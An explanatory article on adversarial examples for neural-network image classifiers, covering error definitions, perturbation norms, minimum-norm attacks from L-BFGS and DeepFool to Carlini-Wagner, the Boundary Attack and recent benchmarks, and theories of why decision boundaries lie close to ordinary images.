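# How neural network classifiers fail under small and large changes to their input, and how that vulnerability is measured

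## What a classifier does and the ways it can err

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the network gives the right labels on a large set of example pictures. These networks often match or beat people on new pictures of the same kind, but on other pictures they can fail in ways that no person would. In 2013 researchers published pairs of images that look identical to people but get different labels from the same network. A network can also make the opposite error, keeping the same label and high score after a change removes the object from a picture or turns it into a different object.

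### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. Colour images have three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to them (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate results features or activations. The features at any one layer are also a list of numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a "feature space". The last layer turns the final features into one raw score per class, called a logit.

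The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a cat picture to which a classifier assigns logits of 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier chooses the class with the largest value as its label, so it mislabels the cat with a confidence of 0.87.

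Any link between the 0.87 and how often the classifier is right comes from training, not from that calculation. For each training image, the procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the true class (2.04 for this cat), and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, so confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The softmax values must also sum to one over the listed classes, so a network whose classes are ten animals still divides all its confidence among them when the photograph shows a teapot.

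### Regions, boundaries and the usual datasets

If an image had only two greyscale pixels, every possible image would be a point on a square, with one pixel's brightness as its horizontal position and the other's as its vertical position. Colouring each point by the label the classifier gives it fills the square with patches, one or more for each class. All the points of one colour make up that class's decision region, and the line where two colours meet is a decision boundary. On the boundary, the two highest logits are equal. Away from it, the gap between them usually widens and confidence rises quickly. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99.

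The training images can be drawn on the sheet as dots, which might form a few small clusters. Colour still covers the whole sheet, because the classifier's arithmetic yields a label for any input. Training determines the colour at the dots, but elsewhere the colour is whatever the trained weights happen to produce.

The same drawing for real images would have far more axes. Much of the research uses one of three image collections. MNIST consists of grey handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a list of 3,072 values. ImageNet, in its usual form, has photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph has 150,528 values.

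Some newer systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs to vectors in a shared space. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each candidate class. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives "A photo of a {label}" as the usual template. The program computes the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and each phrase's vector, then picks the class with the highest cosine. The scaled cosines serve as the logits that are passed through softmax. The phrases therefore replace an ordinary classifier's last layer. CLIP still has decision regions and boundaries, but they move when someone edits the list of phrases.

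### The size of a change

A perturbation is a list δ of changes added to an image, with one number for each value in the image. A norm measures its size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the L*p* norm, which is the *p*-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power *p*. With *p* = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean length, L2. As *p* grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm is the largest change to any single value, L-infinity. A few experiments instead use L0, the number of altered pixels.

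Most experiments rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The most common L-infinity budget, 8/255, allows each value to change by at most 8 of the original 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That is hard to see, but every value in the image may change at once. If they all change by the maximum, the L2 length of the change is 8/255 times the square root of the number of values, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has an L2 length of only 1 but is about 32 times the 8/255 budget, so robustness under one norm need not carry over to another.

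Neither norm measures whether a change alters what a picture shows. Muthukumar and colleagues start from an ImageNet photograph of rose hips and apply noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. The fruit stays recognizable in all three. A fourth change with the same norm produces a picture of a different class. A norm budget is a proxy for keeping the true class unchanged, and it is reliable only when the budget is small.

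An attack is a search, usually within such a budget, for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The main defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images perturbed by an attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as two nested problems: an inner search for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most, and an outer adjustment of the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

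### Three errors, measured against an oracle

Calling a label wrong requires a standard of what is right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two functions. The classifier *f* takes any list of pixel values and returns one of its classes. The oracle *O* takes the same list and returns the true class, or an extra symbol, ⊥, if the input belongs to no class. In practice, people serve as the oracle. For handwritten digits, *O* returns the digit people see in the image, or ⊥ if they see none. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives its ground truth an additional label for "nonrelevant or nonsensical" input. It requires the ground truth to be correct even on images that would never turn up in a dataset, because perturbed photographs are such images.

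The oracle assigns the extra symbol for "no class" to most possible images, since almost any arrangement of pixel values looks like static. The classifier assigns a class to every image, including these.

A *sensitivity error* occurs when a small change to an image changes the classifier's label but not the oracle's. The network labels the original image *x* correctly, but for a nearby image *x′*, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*). The image *x′* is the classic adversarial example. The formal definition by Tramèr and colleagues requires only that *f* gives the two images different labels and that the distance between them is at most some budget ε. It assumes that ε is small enough to leave the oracle's label unchanged, so a computer can find and count sensitivity errors without a person looking at the images.

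A *fooling image* is an input *x* that the oracle assigns to no class (*O*(*x*) = ⊥) but for which softmax gives one class a confidence close to one. The definition requires no starting image and no norm. Since *f* has to return some class, the label alone is hardly a mistake. The error is the high confidence, because a network with ten classes could have given 0.1 to each. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, treat such images as a second kind of failure, related to adversarial examples, and stress that they lie far from all training data by any reasonable measure of distance.

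An *invariance error* occurs when changing *x* to *x′* changes the oracle's class but not the classifier's, so *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) but *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*). For example, someone redraws a 3 into a 5 and the network still labels it "3". Tramèr and colleagues also require that *O*(*x′*) is not ⊥, meaning that the oracle must still assign *x′* a class. Without this condition, erasing the digit would also count as an invariance error, as would some fooling images. Identifying an invariance error requires someone to look at *x′* and give its class.

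### One wrong image, two descriptions

A sensitivity error is an overreaction to a change in the input, and an invariance error is a failure to react to one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) observed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this contrast depends on a limit on the size of the change. Without that limit, the same image can be both kinds of error. Suppose a network labels an image "3" that people read as an 8. Compared with another 8 that the network labels correctly, the image is a sensitivity error, because the network's label changes while the true class stays the same. Compared with a correctly labelled 3, it is an invariance error, because the true class changes while the network's label stays the same. In the paper's notation, the image *x′* equals both *x*₁ + δ₁ and *x*₂ + δ₂, and the "key difference is the change of reference".

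Tramèr and colleagues point out that invariance errors are trivial to find if any perturbation is allowed. Given a correctly labelled 3, an attacker only has to find an ordinary image of another digit that the network mistakes for a 3. Tramèr and colleagues therefore keep the limit ε on the size of the perturbation. If ε is so small that no perturbation within it changes the true class, every error within it is a sensitivity error, and invariance errors appear only at larger sizes. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on size, but their definition can require two images with different true classes to share all their logits, or all their features at some layer, as well as a predicted label. An ordinary misclassified digit would not normally meet this stricter requirement, so the search is no longer trivial.

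### Competing definitions of an adversarial example

Smith and Gal remark that "adversarial" has no precise definition, and the literature in fact uses several. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by what each compares with the classifier's label for the perturbed image, *f*(*x′*). The *prediction change* definition compares it with the classifier's earlier label, *f*(*x*). The *corrupted instance* definition compares it with the true class of the original, *O*(*x*), and the *error region* definition with the true class of the perturbed image itself, *O*(*x′*). For an original that the network labels correctly, they count as follows:

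| What happens between *x* and *x′* | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the network's label changes | error | error | error |
| Only the true class changes | no error | no error | error |
| Both change, to the same new class | error | error | no error |

The definitions agree if the network is right about the original and the true class stays the same throughout the budget. That is usually a fair assumption for a photograph and a budget of 8/255. The last two rows, where the definitions contradict each other, matter at larger budgets. A classifier that matched the oracle everywhere would have no adversarial examples under the error region definition. Diochnos and colleagues note that it could still score badly under the other two, because it would correctly change its label whenever the true class changed.

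They also calculated exactly how far apart the scores can be in a simple setting. Inputs are random strings of bits, and both the truth and the learned rule have the form "yes if every bit on a given list is 1", though their lists may differ. Under prediction change, the average number of bit flips needed to reach an adversarial example is about half the length of the learned list. Under the error region definition, the average is at most one more than the length of the shorter list. If the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true one only 5, the learned rule looks very robust by the first measure, at about 50 flips, and fragile by the second, at no more than 6. The gap comes largely from invariance errors, in which setting the 5 bits on the true list to 1 changes the true answer to "yes" while the learned rule still gives "no".

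The prediction-change definition also has the odd consequence that a network that returned "cat" for every input would be perfectly robust. The definition is symmetric too, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether an original image should count as an adversarial example for its neighbour when the two have different labels.

The error region definition avoids these problems but is hard to apply. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say it typically can't be measured because nobody has labels for the perturbed images, so they use the corrupted instance definition. Standard robust accuracy also uses that definition, comparing the network's prediction for every image within the budget with the true class of the original. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe it as a measure of stability rather than correctness. If a perturbation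 within the budget turns one object into another, the network is scored as correct only if it keeps the original label, even though that label is now wrong.

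## How the smallest label-changing perturbation is found

One measure of how fragile a label is would be the distance to the nearest image with a different label. Given an image *x* and a classifier *f*, the task is to find the perturbation δ that

minimizes ‖δ‖, subject to *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with every value of *x* + δ between 0 and 1.

The solution is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its norm is the distance from *x* to the decision boundary. In the *targeted* version, the new label must be a particular class *t*. Solving the targeted version for every *t* and keeping the smallest perturbation also solves the original problem.

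Problems of this type are easy when they are convex, because any search that keeps going downhill then ends at the best solution. Convexity requires the straight line between any two permitted answers to stay within the set of permitted answers. The set of images that a network labels differently from the original rarely meets this condition.

Suppose an image has only two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with no limits on their range, and the classifier labels it "cat" when *x*₂ is greater than *x*₁² and "dog" otherwise. The boundary is a parabola with the cat region inside it. For an image at (0, 2), the boundary straight below is at (0, 0), a distance of 2. The closest boundary points are on the sides of the parabola, at about (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5), each about 1.32 away. Both are solutions, but the line between them runs through the cat region. A search that moves straight down misses both.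 In a real network, the boundary bends in thousands of dimensions, and a search can easily end at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

An attack can miss a closer image that also gets a different label, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A better attack finds a smaller distance for the same image.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

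A linear classifier with two classes computes a score *g*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and chooses the class by the score's sign. Its boundary is flat, so the shortest path from *x* to the boundary is perpendicular to it, parallel to *w*. Moving one unit along *w* changes the score by ‖*w*‖, the length of *w*. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore |*g*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is −*g*(*x*)*w* / ‖*w*‖².

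If *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *x* = (3, 1.5), the score is 9 + 6 − 5 = 10. The length of *w* is 5, so the distance from *x* to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2. Again ignoring the pixel range, the perturbation is −(10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which leads to the point (1.8, −0.1). The score there is 5.4 − 0.4 − 5 = 0, and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the best perturbation instead changes both values by the same amount. Lowering both by one unit reduces the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43.

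With more than two classes, each logit has its own weights. The distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between that class's logit and the current class's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. If the "dog" logit is 1 below the "cat" logit and the weight difference has length 0.5, the dog boundary is 2 away. If the "truck" logit is 3 below but the weight difference has length 3, the truck boundary is only 1 away.

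### The first search: a penalty and a general-purpose optimizer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem for neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". A label is awkward to optimize because it stays constant and then jumps, which gives a search no direction to follow. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimized

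*c*‖δ‖ + loss(*x* + δ, *t*), with every value of *x* + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss is the one used in training, computed as if *t* were the true class, so it falls as the network's confidence in *t* rises. Unlike the label, the loss changes smoothly and has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, which requires about as much computation as the forward pass that produces the label.

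For a given constant *c*, the minimization uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within set limits. A large *c* keeps the image close to *x*, often too close to change the label, while a small *c* produces an image that the network labels *t* but that differs from *x* more than necessary. The procedure therefore repeats the minimization with different values of *c* to look for the closest image that the network labels *t*. The result would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is an approximation.

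Szegedy and colleagues found a visually similar adversarial example for every image they tried. One small MNIST network misclassified all its training images after perturbations with a root-mean-square change of only 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of images, so random sampling near an image is a very poor way to find the boundary.

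### One step with a fixed budget

The L-BFGS search took seconds per image even on MNIST. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the true class).

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known example, in which an ε of 0.007 makes a classifier label an image of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

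For a linear classifier, this method makes the best possible use of an L-infinity budget, but it doesn't search for the smallest budget that changes the label. In the worked example above, a budget of 2 moves both values by 2, although 1.43 would be enough, and a budget of 1 is too small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method is designed for speed and should not be expected to produce minimal perturbations.

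The fast gradient sign method gives a rough measure of distance if one tries many values of ε and keeps the smallest that works, but the direction still comes from the gradient at the original image. When Carlini and Wagner did this on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen target classes, the method reached the target for only 51 percent of images, with an average L-infinity perturbation size of 0.029. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, succeeded on every image with an average of 0.014.

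### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the exact linear solution again and again. Near any given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients of its class scores. Write *Z*ₖ for the score of class *k* and *c* for the original label. DeepFool then works as follows:

1. At the current image, compute for every other class *k* the gap |*Z*ₖ − *Z*_c| and the difference in gradients, *v*ₖ = ∇*Z*ₖ − ∇*Z*_c.
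2. Choose the class with the smallest ratio of gap to ‖*v*ₖ‖. It has the nearest boundary according to the linear approximation.
3. Move the image by gap × *v*ₖ / ‖*v*ₖ‖², which would land exactly on that boundary if the network were linear.
4. If the label is still *c*, return to step 1.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. The last step often ends on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the perturbation by 2 percent to cross it. Most images need fewer than three steps.

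DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In the parabola example, the gradient of *x*₂ − *x*₁² at (0, 2) points straight up, so DeepFool moves straight down to (0, 0) and stops. The resulting distance is slightly more than 2, about 50% more than the true minimum of 1.32.

Their experiments measured the L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's own L2 length, averaged over the test images:

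| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS search | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 4 to 23 percent smaller than those of the L-BFGS search. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool changed the label with a perturbation of about 0.2 percent of the image's Euclidean length, while the fast gradient sign method needed about 25 times as much. The GoogLeNet comparison puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because it is designed for L-infinity and had to use a single ε large enough to fool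 the network on 90 percent of the images. Measured in L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its perturbations were two to three times the size of DeepFool's.

A loose estimate can also mislead about whether a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign images and tracked its robustness with both methods. The fast gradient sign estimate exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first round.

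### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties for the penalty approach. The training loss that Szegedy's group had used came out worst, with perturbations up to three times as large as those from the best penalty. The softmax causes the problem. Near a confidently labelled image, the softmax value of the target class barely responds to any change, so the search needs a very large penalty weight to start moving. Closer to the boundary, they measured a gradient about half a million times as steep. The weight is then much too large, and the search moves towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small.

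Logits change much more evenly along the way. The attack therefore uses the logits *Z* directly and minimizes

‖δ‖² + *c* · max( largest *Z*ᵢ with *i* ≠ *t*, minus *Z*ₜ, 0 ).

The second term measures how far the target class trails the leading class. It is zero once the target class leads, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the algorithm then only reduces the distance. The training loss, by contrast, continues to fall as confidence in the target class grows beyond that point.

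To keep pixel values in range, the attack writes each one as (tanh(*u*) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any *u*, and then searches over *u* without limits. It finds *c* by binary search, and the original tests used 20 values of *c* with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. The attack also starts from several random points near the image. On the parabola, a search that begins exactly at (0, 2) has no gradient to the left or right, but one that begins slightly to the side can move towards the nearer side of the curve.

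For the easiest target class, the average L2 distance fell from DeepFool's 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet. If these figures are right, DeepFool overestimated the distance by factors of about 1.6, 5 and 2.8.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also showed that defensive distillation, a training method, had hindered earlier searches for adversarial perturbations without eliminating the perturbations. Distillation made the logits more than 80 times larger, which pushed the softmax values so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero. Earlier attacks then succeeded on 0.5 percent of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, with an average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary network.

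### Searching with labels alone

The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses no gradients, logits or confidence values. It needs only the label that the classifier returns for each image submitted. It also works in the opposite direction from the other methods, starting far from the original image and moving closer:

1. Draw random pixel values until the classifier gives the result a different label from the original's. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class instead.
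2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still different from the original's, take a small step towards the original. If it is still different after that, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back and draw another direction.
4. Adjust the step sizes and repeat.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image on the side where its label is changed. The algorithm shortens the sideways steps when far fewer do and lengthens them when more do. The steps towards the original image shrink as the perturbed image gets closer to it, and the search ends when their length approaches zero.

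Brendel and colleagues compared this attack with the gradient-based ones, using Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Converted to L2 lengths, their median distances are:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

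The Boundary Attack matches the results of methods that use the network's internals, but it needed about 1.2 million forward passes per ImageNet image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward.

The table also gives reason to doubt that DeepFool overestimates the smallest perturbation fivefold on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner figure of 0.15 is close to the 0.17 in the original paper, but DeepFool's has dropped from 0.85 to 0.13. Much of this gap is probably due to the code, since Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Brendel and colleagues took theirs from a public library. Brendel and colleagues also report medians, which a few very bad results hardly affect.

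In another test, ten runs of the Boundary Attack on a single image ended at two distinct perturbations of similar size, so the problem seen with the parabola also occurs in a real network.

### Current attacks and how they compare

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* described the attacks available by 2019 as either gradient-based and "fast but brittle" or label-based and reliable but slow. The Carlini-Wagner attack was also too slow for many uses. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) introduced DDN, a faster replacement with no penalty constant to tune. Each step moves a set distance along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks if the label has changed and grows if it has not, so the image crosses the decision boundary repeatedly while moving along it to points closer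 to the original image. A later attack, FMN, extends the method to other norms. PDPGD keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during the search, which removes the outer loop over *c*.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, most of them defended, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Nobody knows the true minimum for these networks, so the benchmark uses the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image as its reference. An attack that always matches this distance scores 100.

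DDN led under L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scoring 92.9 on CIFAR-10. σ-zero led under L0, the number of altered values, with 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet. Under L1, the sum of the absolute changes, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2 and APGD led on ImageNet with 98. APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adapts its step size, so the benchmark searched over budgets to get a distance estimate from it. A version of APGD that tries several target classes led under L-infinity, with 97.6 on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 on ImageNet. The older methods did badly on CIFAR-10. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 41 and 32 under L2, and the fast gradient sign method scored 63 under L-infinity.

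These scores place an attack's average distance on a scale from 100, the best known average, to 0, the distance at which the best attacks have fooled the network on every image. The scores are therefore not ratios of distances. If those two distances were 1 and 3, a score of 41 would mean an average of about 2.2, more than double the best known value, and DDN's 92.9 would mean about 1.14.

Small differences in code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9, but another library's version scored 26 because it used five random restarts instead of one and ran out of allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the few attacks that consistently beat the rest.

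No single attack was best on every image, so the strongest current estimates combine several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) built such combinations from seven minimum-norm attacks. One of the attacks, APGD-min, is new; it adapts its radius much as FMN does and takes its first radius from the linear distance formula. The procedure divides a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks according to how much each adds to the others, then keeps the smallest perturbation found. Under L2, it split the budget among PDGD (a relative of PDPGD), ALMA and APGD-min, and gave none to DDN.

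On 13 defended networks not used to choose the mix, the largest combinations averaged 98.9 under L1 and 99.6 under both L2 and L-infinity. The scale is again relative, and 100 is the result of running every attack in the pool at full length. A score of 99.6 is therefore weak evidence of how close the result is to the true minimum, especially if a defence hides its gradients, since all seven attacks depend on them. As Scionis and colleagues note, extra passes can lower the estimated distance, making a network look weaker, but can't raise it.

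Even good attacks miss some perturbations that would change the label. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran APGD with an L1 budget of 20 on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer. The attack succeeded on 63.5 percent of the images that the network had labelled correctly. When they also limited the change in any single value to 4/255, success rose to 67.25 percent. Every perturbation that meets both limits also meets the first, so the first search had missed valid perturbations on at least 3.75 percent of the images.

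## Why a decision boundary lies so close to ordinary images

On CIFAR-10, good attacks typically change an undefended network's label with a perturbation of L2 length about 0.15, while random noise usually has to be many times longer. Adversarial perturbations also *transfer*, meaning that a perturbation computed for one network often causes another with a different design or different training images to misclassify images.

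Researchers first guessed that decision boundaries lie close to ordinary images because deep networks are extremely nonlinear, which might scatter small pockets of wrong labels throughout image space. But this makes it hard to explain why an altered image that fools one network can also fool another, because two separately trained networks would need to have their pockets in the same places.

### Many small changes that add up

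In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If every input value of a linear classifier changes by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the effects on the score all have the same sign and add up to ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Adding inputs therefore increases the total effect, even though each input still changes by only ε.

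A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose each value has a weight of size 0.01 in the classifier's score and changes by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.017. The aligned change is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. If the score is the gap between two logits, the aligned change can overturn a gap of 0.9, which corresponds to a two-class confidence of 0.71.

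Although neural networks are nonlinear, many of their parts are nearly linear because designers choose parts that are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a perturbation designed for a linear classifier to work on a network too, and tested this with the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. A deep "maxout" network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4 percent of the perturbed digits with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. As they increased ε, the network's logits changed along nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, so the errors occupied broad regions rather than small pockets.

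A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns, mislabelled 55.4 percent of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent. Linearity could also explain transfer if networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both mislabelled an image, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. When the RBF and maxout networks both mislabelled an image, they agreed only 54.3 percent of the time.

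Later measurements contradict the idea that a network is close to linear around an image. Many networks consist of exactly linear pieces joined at edges. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated every piece on the straight line from an image to a copy altered by the fast gradient sign method. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. Gradients along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 percent on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer pieces along such lines.

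These measurements do not rule out that small changes add up. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can keep the changes aligned even where the network is nonlinear. That may be why, in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method needed a perturbation about half as large as the single-step version did.

In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin raised a different objection, that the number of inputs alone can't explain why the boundary is close. If every pixel of an image becomes four identical pixels with the same weights, a perturbation changes the score four times as much, but the image's own score is also four times as large. They enlarged MNIST digits and found that linear classifiers did not become more vulnerable. For the boundary to be close, the weights must also respond strongly to some directions in which the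 classes hardly differ.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the square-root ratio also holds for L2 distances. Random noise in *d* dimensions has only about 1/√*d* of its length along the shortest path to a flat boundary, so it must be roughly √*d* times longer than that path to reach the boundary.

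For 784-pixel images and random noise that changes the label at most 1 percent of the time, the theorem puts the ratio of the noise's length to the chosen perturbation's length between about 9 and 19. In an experiment with handwritten 4s and 5s, each scaled to length 1, a linear classifier changed its label after a chosen perturbation of average length 0.08 but tolerated random noise of length 0.97, a ratio of about 12, which is within the predicted range. The nearest training image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, much farther than the boundary.

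Fawzi and colleagues also constructed a task that shows how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. Each image contains one line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. All pixels are slightly brighter in the vertical class, by an amount *a*, and darker by *a* in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the line's orientation. Each image is then √*d* · *a* from the boundary, where *d* is the number of pixels, and no perfectly accurate linear classifier can make this distance larger. With four pixels and *a* = 0.05, the distance is 0.1. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the orientation, and its boundary is 0.71 away. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the fragile classifiers are not flexible enough for the task, whereas early guesses had blamed too much flexibility.

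In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a similar contrast for a model in which each class fills a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2ε apart, and the boundary is halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, including the one parallel to the boundary, so nearly every point is about ε from the boundary.

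With ε = 0.05, 10,000 dimensions and points spread evenly through the balls, their theorems give the following limits:

- The classifier mislabels at most about 2 points in a million.
- A chosen perturbation of length 0.1 changes the label of all but about 2 points in a million.
- A random perturbation of the same length changes the label at most about 3 times in 100,000.

They also trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each image they attacked successfully, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, up to ten times the L2 length of the successful attack. In the airplane and cat example, most random perturbations left the label unchanged, even at the largest size. Training with random noise lowered accuracy considerably and gave little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found that noise gave little protection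 on MNIST, where a network trained with it still mislabelled 86 to 90 percent of fast gradient sign images. Training on fast gradient sign images reduced that to 17.9 percent.

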